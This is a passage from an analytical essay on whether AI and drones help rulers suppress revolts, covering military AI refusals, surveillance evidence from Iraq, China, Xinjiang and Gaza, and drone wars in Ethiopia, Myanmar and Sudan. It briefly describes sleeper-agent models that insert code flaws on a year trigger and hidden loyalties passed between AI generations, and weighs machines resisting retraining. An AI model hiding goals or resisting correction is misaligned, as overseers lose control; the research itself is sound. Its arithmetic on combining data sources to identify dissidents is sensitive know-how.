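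That argument is stronger than it may look, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to set military policy. It is much weaker if the danger is a government that changes or ignores the law. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that programming military robots to obey only the commander in chief may be entirely legal under current American law.

When Anthropic held out, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that OpenAI said contained similar limits. The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse a powerful government, but also how much pressure the government can apply in response. A less scrupulous ruler could turn to another company or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download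 and modify. A developer's refusal would protect a population only if the government had no adequate substitute.

Refusal also conflicts with another aim of AI safety, keeping machines under human control. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026 but not yet used in training, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This is a sensible protection against a machine that pursues its own goals, but the people in control might themselves give the criminal orders. The draft would help against a tyrant only if its rules also limited what the controllers could ask for.

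Anthropic's constitution contains the same tension. It prioritizes not undermining appropriate human oversight, so Claude may decline an order but shouldn't use deception or sabotage to prevent its developer from retraining it. If someone steals the model, it should stop helping and become passive. A robot built on these lines could refuse to fire on a crowd but would let the army retrain it. Its refusal might save the crowd that day, but a government that controlled the training could remove the refusal over several months.

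Developers could also make the machines resist retraining, but a military robot that decides for itself when its government has become illegitimate is frightening too, because it might be wrong. Most practical proposals therefore don't rely on the machine's judgment. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules would restrain an elected leader who still had to answer to a legislature and courts, but a dictator would have no reason to adopt the limit on one person's control.

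### Whether a ruler could trust the machines

He might adopt the first for his own protection, because an automated army could turn against him too. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already built small examples of "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until it is time to act on it. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear could also spread, because one generation of AI could pass them on to the next while helping to build it.

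In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that a traitor might need only 10 percent of an army's machines if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This gives a ruler an awkward choice, because machines that wait for clear legal authority before acting are less likely to massacre anyone but may also do nothing while somebody else takes over.

A ruler can check whether a robot will obey in ways he can't check a soldier. He can test its software thousands of times with simulated crowds and coups, and inspect its records afterwards. But he probably can't understand the tests himself, so he would have to trust the engineers who ran them. Those engineers might well gain the kind of power over him that the Praetorian Guard had over Roman emperors, in which case he would have to pay for their loyalty.

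Dictators have traditionally protected themselves by dividing their forces, as Omar al-Bashir did in Sudan when he built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, to balance the army. A ruler could do the same with robots from two suppliers, or use human guards to watch the machines. Divided forces make a coup harder to organise, but they can also fight each other. Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023, and the fighting destroyed much of Khartoum.

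## Whether AI surveillance can find rebels and prevent revolts

An obedient army, human or robotic, still has to know whom to arrest or attack. Governments have used surveillance technology long enough for researchers to measure how much it helps identify these people, though nearly all the evidence concerns simpler systems than those of 2026.

### Why governments know so little

In his influential book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that governments usually learn who the rebels are from neighbors who denounce them. Informing is dangerous if the rebels can come back at night, so people do it mainly where the government can protect them. Few rebels are left to denounce where the government has complete control, and nobody dares to denounce them where the rebels have complete control. Where the two sides contest an area equally, people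 are too frightened to inform for either. Kalyvas therefore expects selective violence, which targets particular individuals, to be most common where one side dominates but the other still has some supporters.

If Kalyvas is right, a government must control a village before it can learn much about the people in it. He also warns that many denunciations are malicious because people use them to settle private quarrels. Some of the denunciations in Vietnam's files on suspects were malicious.

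*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) describes two extensions of Berman, Shapiro and Felter's model of tips. They suggest that civilians start informing at a lower level of rebel violence if the government's forces harm fewer bystanders, or if the rebels are less able to punish informers. The first fits surveys in Afghanistan cited by Shaver and Shapiro (2017), in which people who said that foreign troops had harmed them were less supportive of those troops and more supportive of the Taliban.

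Technology could make informing safer, or it could replace informers with cameras and intercepted messages. Replacing informers matters more to a hated government, which can't expect many people to volunteer information.

### The arithmetic of looking for rebels

Suppose a country of 10 million people has 10,000 rebels. The police run a program on the whole population that correctly classifies 99 percent of rebels and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,900 rebels and misses 100. It also flags 99,900 people who are not rebels, so only about 9 percent of the people it flags are rebels.

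Bayes's rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Before the program screens a person, the odds that he or she is a rebel are 1 to 999. The program is 99 times as likely to flag a rebel as a non-rebel, so a flag multiplies the odds by 99. They become 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10.

A second source of data makes the list much more accurate. Suppose the first program used phone records, and the police then check everyone it flagged against financial records with an equally accurate program. The second program flags 9,801 of the rebels and 999 of the innocents on the first list, so 91 percent of the people on the new list are rebels. A third check of the same quality would leave about 9,700 rebels and ten innocents.

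This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that they make their mistakes about different people. A rebel's brother may phone him, send him money and visit the same village, so several sources would wrongly flag the brother. If the second program flagged half of the innocent people on the first list, 49,950 of them would remain, and only 16 percent of the people on the new list would be rebels. The police would also struggle to measure these error rates, because they would need a large sample of people whose loyalties they already knew, and the rebels they have caught may differ from those still at large.

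How much the errors matter depends on what the police do with the list. Even the first list narrows 10 million people down to about 110,000. At two hours per file, 122 analysts working 1,800 hours each could read every file in a year. Following each person for 80 hours would take nearly 4,900 officers a year, which a police state could also manage. But if the government killed everyone on the list, it would kill ten innocent people for every rebel.

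### What mobile phones did in Iraq

Violence in Iraq fell as mobile phone networks spread, which is some of the best evidence that technology can ease the identification problem. At the beginning of 2004, less than 10 percent of Iraqis lived in areas with coverage. Five years later, a single company had more than 10 million subscribers. Insurgents could use phones to coordinate ambushes and set off bombs, and in 2005 they threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. But phones also made it safer to inform on insurgents and let the Americans intercept their calls.

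Shapiro and Weidmann compared the dates on which about 2,400 towers began operating with military records of 168,730 attacks on American and Iraqi government forces. After allowing for national trends, they found that attacks fell around towers that brought coverage to new areas, by about 40 percent of the average level there, over the following four months. Attacks did not clearly fall around towers that only added capacity. If companies had simply been good at predicting where violence was about to fall, attacks should have fallen around both kinds. People who had built the network also told the researchers that the timing of construction depended mainly on marketing plans, officials and land ownership disputes.

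The effect across whole districts was smaller. About two more towers in a district predicted roughly 10 percent fewer attacks the next month, and the effect faded after about two months.

Shapiro and Weidmann think tips explain most of this. Interception mainly helps to catch commanders who operate over a wide area, so it should have reduced violence across a district rather than especially around each new tower. The effect was also largest in Sunni areas, where informing had probably been most dangerous. They can't test this explanation directly, because the records of tips and intercepted calls are secret.

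In Africa, by contrast, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found that new phone coverage was associated with slightly more conflict. Many African governments lacked the means to act on tips, though phones may also have made violence more likely to be reported. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, attribute such differences to two competing effects. Phones help rebels organise, but they also help civilians inform on the rebels. The Iraqi insurgents who wanted more masts seem to have misjudged which effect would be larger.

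The Iraqi result depended on civilians who wanted the insurgents caught and soldiers who could reach them. It supports the idea that better communication helps a government with some popular support, but it provides little evidence about whether machines can make up for a lack of that support.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI itself comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined procurement records with 9,267 episodes of unrest that the news media reported between 2014 and 2020. It found that police departments bought more facial recognition after unrest. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, because the places with the most AI would be the ones that already had the most unrest.

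Beraja and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to select combinations of weather measures that predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. It chose from 18 measures, such as rainfall, thunder and visibility. They then compared prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, and found that weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half.

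Cameras without the AI had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by institutions such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the effect appeared only because well-run, modern cities are calmer. But the main estimate is at the edge of statistical significance, and places that bought more police AI may have differed in other ways. The count of unrest also includes demands and threats, such as boycott threats, and not only protests.

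The method also measures only how AI affects unrest that depends on the weather. This limit matters more for uprisings, because people who would stay home because of a thunderstorm are probably easier to deter than people willing to risk their lives. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason China is stable.

A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is evidence that surveillance can reduce the number of people a government needs, though not to zero with current technology. Han Zhang argues that information alone doesn't prevent protest, because local police and neighbourhood workers have to act on it (summarised in the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, 2026). Governments have also struggled to check whether these people actually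 patrol. Location tracking could help with that, whereas the Afghan army's biometric payroll relied on commanders to report who was present.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier Chinese system, the Golden Shield Project, which gave police population databases, ways to track identity cards, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that didn't yet. Xu found that the system led counties to arrest more political activists and to spend more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods.

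Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from the mildly unhappy has to keep the whole population fairly content. This won't satisfy the committed opponents, but it deprives them of followers. A ruler who can identify the committed opponents can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. The spending pattern fits this theory, though it can't show that officials reasoned this way. The pattern also suggests that surveillance can make life worse even for people who never think of rebelling.

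### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has gone furthest with AI surveillance in Xinjiang, a north-western region of about 24 million people in 2017, nearly half of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine information about individuals. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), its sources include medical and utility records, phone data, records of second-hand car sales, and cameras with software intended to recognise Uyghurs. Officials also enter reports about people's religious practices, such as donations to mosques.

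The platform collected data with advanced technology but used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that it could send officials to investigate people for using too much electricity or often avoiding their front door. According to a Chinese document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

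All this took a very large number of people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for about 90,000 police and security jobs in the year from August 2016. Filling them all would have added nearly 4 people per 1,000 inhabitants to the existing force. By 2018, according to Chinese state media, about 1.1 million officials were also regularly staying with local families, mostly from minorities. The officials reported on what the families did and believed. There were about 45 of these officials per 1,000 inhabitants, more than twice the usual benchmark for counterinsurgency, though they did this part-time and most were unarmed. The same ratio across all of China would require about 63 million officials.

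Outside estimates commonly put the number of people detained at a million or more. The government says there have been no terrorist attacks in the region since 2017, and no large revolt has followed. It seems to have got this result largely by accepting that it would detain a vast number of people who weren't threats. Data helped officials sort and control an entire people, but the campaign doesn't show that software could tell which of them would have become violent. The government could also draw on a much larger majority population elsewhere, an advantage that a ruler opposed by most of the country would lack.

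### Choosing targets in war

One might have expected Syria's government to become more selective when it could read what people wrote online. Gohdes (2024) explains in *Repression in the Digital Age* that Syria and Iran both have highly centralised internet infrastructure, which helps their governments monitor or restrict the network.

An early version of the analysis, which Gohdes (2014) presented at a hackers' conference, used records of 191,369 killings between March 2011 and April 2014. For a later study, Gohdes trained software to classify more than 60,000 records of killings by the government according to whether the victim had been a particular target. Hertie School's summary of the result, *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, reports that the government's violence was more targeted where people had more internet access and more indiscriminate where it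 restricted access.

This fits the view that monitoring helps a government choose its victims. But a government may also leave the internet on in districts it controls, where Kalyvas would expect selective violence anyway. Even where the internet was fully accessible, only about one killing in four was targeted in the early results, so surveillance hardly made Assad's forces precise.

Israel's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza shows how much harm even a low error rate can do. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Sania and colleagues give its reported error rate as 10 percent and add that the signs it used included frequent changes of phone or address, which are common among civilians in a war.

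If 10 percent of the 37,000 were innocent, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people. In a population of a little over 2 million, that is fewer than two per 1,000, a much lower rate of false alarms than in the worked example. Yet it is a terrible number of errors in a list of people to kill, and strikes on homes also killed the targets' families and neighbours. Nobody outside the Israeli army can check the 10 percent figure, which depends partly on who counts as a militant. The army denies that it used AI to identify militants and describes the system as a database for comparing intelligence. It also says that analysts verified each target, which conflicts with the accounts of 20-second approvals.

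The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 raised similar questions about speed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's Maven system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

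Most buildings don't move and aren't disguised, so they should be easier to target than rebels. Yet if the press reports are right, a military with excellent sensors attacked a school because of an old record.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better software will never let rulers reliably identify future rebels. Any system that rates people by risk needs a threshold at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police catch more opponents but also punish more innocent people, who grow angry and learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. If it is higher, the police punish fewer innocent people but miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

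They give three reasons why it will persist. Active opponents are rare, so false alarms will outnumber real ones. People also change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for, by using code words or leaving their phones at home, so a program trained on last year's opponents goes out of date. The data are unreliable too, because local officials hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant, and companies oversell their products. Having people check every alert would catch some mistakes but lose much of the speed that made the software attractive.

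Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health code that China used during the pandemic, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status and could confine someone with a red code to their home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them travelling to protest about their frozen bank deposits. That November, crowds in several cities protested against the lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper as a reference to censorship. The government lifted most restrictions in December but detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tight and loose control "threshold whiplash".

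They also think surveillance works partly by bluff, because people behave as if the police could see everything until they watch the system fail. This fits evidence from China, where *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan 2025) found that monitoring made people more likely to follow everyday rules but that the effect faded as they got used to it. In Iran, cameras used to detect women without headscarves did not end their defiance or prevent the revolt of January 2026, which the government put down by shooting people.

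The health code is weaker evidence than it looks, because it restricted almost everyone's life and much of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves. A system that quietly monitored a few thousand activists would give most people far less reason to protest.

The argument from rarity also proves less than Anastasopoulos and Lian say. They imagine a million people with ten real threats among them, and a system that is 99 percent accurate but still flags thousands of innocent people. More evidence can change this arithmetic, although they write that no amount of processing power can. Two further independent checks of the same quality would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from roughly 10,000 to about one, and would probably still catch nine or ten of the real threats. Such checks are hard to find, but that is a practical problem. A ruler may be satisfied with much less than the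 perfect prediction that the dilemma rules out.

Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is good at confirming someone's identity when the police already have a suspect. This is a large concession, because organisers often have a record of activism or know people who do. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro had led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when they had not yet done anything. The police already had a list of opponents, so they didn't need to predict who might become one.

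### Machines that read everything

The surveillance in these studies mostly matched faces, searched for keywords or followed fixed rules. A large language model could instead read a person's messages, call transcripts and police file, then summarize why they might be dangerous. Amodei's prediction that AI could find disloyalty across a whole population depends on this ability. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI would only move the dilemma elsewhere, but language models affect their three reasons to different degrees.

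Rebels are rare, and models would help find them by doing the first reading of each file. In the worked example, that would save the work of 122 analysts, and the government could repeat the reading every week. But reading the same messages twice doesn't provide a second independent source, and two models with similar training may well make the same mistakes. Independent evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a search or an undercover officer.

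Language models weaken the argument about adaptation much more. A keyword filter can't detect dissent expressed through a blank sheet of paper or new slang, but a language model can often infer the meaning from the surrounding conversation. Opponents could still meet in person without their phones, though recruiting strangers or organising in several cities at once would then be much slower. Rebels could also use AI to flood the police with invented plots, perhaps ones that implicate loyal officials. Someone with a grudge could forge messages to incriminate a neighbour, a more convincing form of the malicious denunciations Kalyvas describes.

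AI's effect on officials' dishonesty is harder to predict. A ruler could have a model compare local officials' reports with citizens' complaints, and so discover that a town the officials had called calm was furious. But officials would then try to control what the model could read. And if the ruler punishes people for bad news, engineers may adjust the system until it produces good news.

The economist Timur Kuran argues that many people hide their dislike of a regime and will oppose it openly only if enough others do so first. Until the first large crowd appears, most of the people who will join it have made no plan that the police could discover. A model that read and understood everything might measure private discontent quite accurately and still be unable to predict when it would turn into a revolt, because that depends on small events and on what people see one another do.

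Language models therefore probably weaken the calibration dilemma a good deal when a government faces an organised conspiracy, whose members have to communicate, and much less when it faces a sudden mass protest. This is a judgment about what the technology can do, since the measured effects on tips, protests, spending and killings all come from periods before governments could have used such models on a large scale.

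### Before and after a revolt begins

Research from Guatemala gives some support to the expectation that surveillance helps most in a movement's first weeks. Xu cites Christopher Sullivan's finding that police there could destroy opposition groups by repeatedly attacking their secret organising, while repressing open protest led to a backlash and more dissent. A government that can identify organisers early can disrupt more of their secret work and may have less open protest to repress.

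Knowing protesters' names helps a government much less once hundreds of thousands of them are in the streets. The police can't arrest them all, and the government's survival may depend on whether its forces will shoot.

Gohdes described in 2014 how a government facing an uprising also has to choose between monitoring the internet and shutting it down. A shutdown makes it harder for protesters to coordinate, but it also cuts off messages that would show the police what they are planning. Egypt's government shut down mobile phones during the 2011 protests and Iran's cut off the internet in January 2026, and both gave up a source of information when events were moving fastest.

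Surveillance is also harder to use during an armed revolt, because cameras need electricity and a connection, and somebody has to reach the suspects they identify. Rebels who take over a district can destroy the cameras and attack anyone who still works with the police. The government may be left with drones and intercepted signals, much as the Americans were in Pakistan's tribal areas. Years of records would give it far more information about the residents than the Americans had, but those records would become less accurate as people moved, changed phones and joined one side or the other.

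Surveillance becomes useful again if the revolt fails, because the police can use old footage and phone data to find people who took part. The risk of being identified later can also deter people from joining, if they expect the government to win.

A government that relies on preventing revolts may be less prepared for one that breaks out anyway. If it also cuts public services for years, as Xu's findings suggest it might, the police may stop many small conspiracies while more and more people gain a reason to join the first protest the police fail to prevent.

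## Whether armed drones favour governments or rebels

If a revolt turns violent, both sides will probably use drones. Noah Smith expects cheap autonomous drones to let rulers ignore public opinion, while T.X. Hammes and Paul Scharre expect autonomous weapons to help the weaker side. Wars since 2021 provide some evidence for each view.

### Orwell's rule

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that despots tend to prosper when the most important weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. Even the poorest countries could get rifles, which were cheap and easy to smuggle, so Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for their independence, "sometimes with success". He thought every military development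 since the rifle had favoured the state.

A single small drone looks like one of Orwell's democratic weapons, but a large drone force is more like one of his bombers. *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026) reports that rebels there have built long-range drones for about $5,000 each, with parts that smugglers bring across the border. Many attack drones fly only once, whereas a rifle lasts for years, so an army that relies on drones needs a constant supply of them, as it does of ammunition. To use thousands effectively, it also needs factories, chips, software, trained pilots, and radio or satellite links that the enemy can't cut.

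Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A jammer can disable a drone from a distance by cutting its link to the pilot, which nobody could do to a musket. In *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)*, the technology blogger Austin Vernon (2024) expects AI targeting, parts that resist jamming and cheap interceptors to favour whoever can produce on a large scale, provided the technology stops changing so quickly. While it is changing fast, a workshop that can alter its designs every week may do better than a factory that adapts more slowly.

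Rebels also tend to get new technology late. A Hoover Institution paper on insurgents and new weapons draws on its author's work with ten insurgent groups in the 1980s, all of which refused cutting-edge equipment because they didn't trust their lives to it. Commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s, but insurgents didn't use them for surveillance until 2014 or for attacks until 2016, by which time hobbyists everywhere had them. The paper still predicts that cheap autonomous drones will eventually favour insurgents. A government might have several years' advantage before then, which could be long enough to win a war.

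Orwell's rule also leaves out Smith's point that guns favoured whoever could motivate large numbers of people. If a few people can direct hundreds of drones, even cheap drones could help a small, rich faction as much as a mass movement.

### What happens as both sides buy more

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues point out in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most research on new military technology has assumed that drones make attacking easier than defending, but has not tested this.

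The answer may change with the number of drones. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models invasions and cyberattacks in which the attacker and defender both invest more while the ratio of their investments stays the same. In these models, increasing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In the invasion model, the defender spreads its forces evenly along a line and the attacker concentrates on a few points. Suppose two sides fight over ten outposts this way with drones. One defending drone stops one attacking drone, and neither side can use more than ten drones at any outpost.

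| Drones on each side | Defenders at each outpost | Outposts attacked | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

As both sides add drones, the attacker benefits until each side has 50, because the defenders are thinly spread. After that, the gaps in the defence close, and when each side has 100, every outpost has as many defenders as it can use.

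This result depends on the limit of ten drones per outpost. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a similar limit applies to missiles, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a solid barrier. In the missile model they borrow, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits the target. If *Q* is 1, *P* is 0.7 and the defender has two interceptors for each missile, 9 percent get through. That is 9 out of 100 missiles or 90 out of 1,000, so when both sides grow in proportion, the attacker always benefits.

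Drones can hover, coordinate, and take on several attackers in turn, so a defender might be able to fill the air around a target with them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that large swarms will eventually favour defenders.

A government can usually afford many more drones than the rebels, so it might close the gaps in its defences around the presidential palace and the main bases quite early. But it also has far more to defend. At ten drones per place, protecting 1,000 places would take 10,000 drones, and the rebels could concentrate their attacks on whichever places the government left thinly guarded. Rebels face the same problem once they hold towns that they must defend.

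Such models are a rough guide at best. Garfinkel and Dafoe note in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defence.

### Ethiopia

In late 2021, drones helped to save Ethiopia's government. Its war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which had run the northern region of Tigray, began in November 2020. By the autumn of 2021, Tigrayan forces were advancing on the capital, Addis Ababa. Terrorism Monitor's *Ethiopia's Tigray Defense Forces Advance Toward Addis Ababa* reports that bombing and newly acquired drones at first failed to push them back. At the end of October, they claimed to have captured two towns on the main road to Addis Ababa, roughly 200 miles from the city.

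By mid-December the Tigrayans had withdrawn to Tigray. The government had received three Chinese-made Wing Loong drones in September, and in November the United Arab Emirates deployed six more, according to the website Ethiopanorama. The government also had two Iranian-made armed drones and some smaller Emirati ones. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Identifying the Drone-Launched Munitions Used in Ethiopian Air Strikes* adds the Turkish TB2 to this list. The Tigrayans had almost nothing that could shoot down aircraft at the height the drones flew. Rebels told reporters that attacks on their convoys had made it impossible to advance (The Times' *Civilians are drone warfare guinea pigs in Ethiopia* (2022)). Responsible Statecraft's *How foreign drone intervention and more turned tide for Abiy in Ethiopia* (2021) credits "a massive drone campaign" with saving the government.

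Crisis Group's *Tigrayan Forces Retreat in Ethiopia* (2021) notes that Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed had also called on citizens to enlist. Regional militias that had often failed to coordinate with the army were now fighting effectively alongside it, according to *The Window for a Negotiated Settlement in Ethiopia's War is Closing*. The timing and the rebels' account suggest that the drones mattered a great deal, but not that they would have been enough without the ground troops.

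By Orwell's rule these drones belong with the bombers, because the government had only a few and depended on foreign states to supply them. Their target, an army driving down a main road, was also unusually easy to identify, as North Vietnam's tanks were in 1975. The drones helped to stop the march on the capital, but the war continued until a peace agreement in November 2022.

Fighting resumed in September 2026. TPLF fighters seized the airport at Mekelle, Tigray's capital, on 23 September, and federal forces later retook it. A drone hit a Tigrayan television station on 27 September, but a humanitarian source said the rebels were still gaining ground (AFP's *Tigray TV station hit by drone, rebels advance in north Ethiopia* (2026)). The TPLF then withdrew from Mekelle, and government-allied fighters, some of them former members of the TPLF's armed wing, entered on 4 October. Their commander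 told AP that his side was conducting drone strikes, which AP could not confirm. He also said his men were policing the city to prevent looting (AP's *Ethiopian commander reports drone strikes in Tigray as markets reopen* (2026)), a job for which even a government with drones needed people, preferably local ones.

Strikes continued outside the city. On 30 October a drone killed at least 12 people in the town of Rama as they gathered grain from a truck damaged the night before, according to Anadolu's *Drone strike kills 12 civilians collecting grain in Ethiopia's Tigray region*. Diarra (2026), in *Drone Strike Injures Civilians in Ethiopia*, reports two more strikes in mid-November.

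### Myanmar

In Myanmar the rebels had the advantage in drones at first, but the army caught up. The army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many young protesters fled to the countryside, formed armed groups and joined forces with ethnic armies that had been fighting for decades. The new groups had popular support but very few guns and no aircraft.

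*How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes how these groups armed commercial drones designed for farming and photography, which let them attack fortified outposts that had been almost untouchable. ACLED, a research group that records armed violence around the world, dates their first drone attack to December 2021. *The war from the sky* (ACLED, 2025) counts more than 2,100 of their drone strikes in over 600 places by mid-2025. The real number is higher, because ACLED leaves out strikes during battles and counts multiple strikes on the same place in one day as a single strike.

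In late 2023 three of the ethnic armies began a major offensive called Operation 1027, in which they used large numbers of drones to bomb the military's positions. Resistance groups took nearly 100 towns in the first eight months of 2024. The BBC estimated that by the end of that year the military had stable control of only 21 percent of the country. Arnold warns against attributing these gains to drones alone. Drones couldn't make up for shortages of ammunition and heavy weapons or for poor coordination between small units, and the biggest gains came after experienced, well-armed ethnic armies joined in.

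The army then improved its own drones with Chinese and Russian help. It reportedly ordered thousands of parts from China, formed a drone unit in early 2024 and copied some of the rebels' designs. It also made the rebels' drones harder to get and use. In September 2024 it asked China to stop exports to the resistance, and China later closed some border crossings. A farming drone that cost $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 in 2025. ACLED reports that the army also put better jammers at almost all its major bases. One small group lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025), ACLED's analyst said that resistance drone units could not match the army's resources. Kannan cites a count of 55 drone strikes in the first eight weeks of 2026, 40 of them by the army.

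The rebels' lead therefore lasted about three years. Ties with other governments helped the army find the kind of "answer" Orwell had in mind.

But the recovery wasn't only due to drones. The army began conscription in 2024, and RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, credits this with enabling the counteroffensives of 2025. The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025) reports that ordinary air strikes were still the army's most common tactic, though reconnaissance drones increasingly guided them. ACLED counted 1,134 air strikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 197 in the same months of 2023.

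Better weapons did not make the army more selective about its targets. ACLED attributes at least 191 deaths by May 2025 to the army's drone strikes, and at least 158 of the dead were civilians. The army may have mistaken some of them for fighters, but it has also bombed schools and clinics.

By late 2026 neither side had won. YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026) described Myanmar as still divided in September. In November the army said it had captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south (ABC News, *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition*, 2026). Two weeks later, Kachin forces in the north took an outpost and cut one of the army's supply routes, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026). Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the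 Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported on 4 December that the army was struggling to retake Rakhine state in the west.

The strongest rebel armies have also learned to jam drones. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that in September 2026 the Arakan Army, which controls most of Rakhine, brought down drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (The Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) reports that resistance drones also threaten the helicopters that supply isolated garrisons, though not the jets that bomb villages. The army's hilltop outposts are therefore vulnerable to being cut off from supplies, as the Afghan army's checkpoints were.

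Drones have replaced some of the artillery of Myanmar's army and perhaps some of its soldiers. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reports that the army turned to using attack drones near the Thai border in November, after it lost many infantrymen and Thailand complained about stray shells. But the army still conscripts men to take and hold ground.

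### Sudan and the Sahel

The war in Sudan shows what a rebel force can do with enough money and foreign support. *Sudan's drone war* (Bellini, 2026) reports that by June 2026 drones had become the deadliest weapon against civilians there. The army has used Iranian and Turkish drones. The Rapid Support Forces, the militia fighting it, has income from gold and, by many accounts, weapons from the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying them. The army blamed the militia for drone strikes in May 2025 on Port Sudan, then the army's seat of government, hundreds of miles from the militia's territory.

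Both sides had drones when Sudan's army retook Khartoum in March 2025, and again that October when the Rapid Support Forces militia captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. Drones alone therefore can't explain who won either battle. The militia is also a poor example of a popular uprising. It began as an arm of the government, has massacred civilians, and can get weapons that a popular movement without a foreign backer could not.

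In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, jihadist groups began dropping explosives from commercial drones around 2023. The governments they are fighting have larger Turkish drones. Mali's army, fighting alongside Russian mercenaries, used these to retake the northern town of Kidal from Tuareg rebels in November 2023. But in September 2025 an al-Qaeda affiliate called JNIM began attacking the tankers that bring fuel to Mali from the coast, and the resulting shortage led the government to close schools for two weeks. The army's drones could hit a group of fighters in the desert, but it had too few drones and soldiers to protect every tanker on hundreds of miles of road.

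### How autonomous the drones were in 2026

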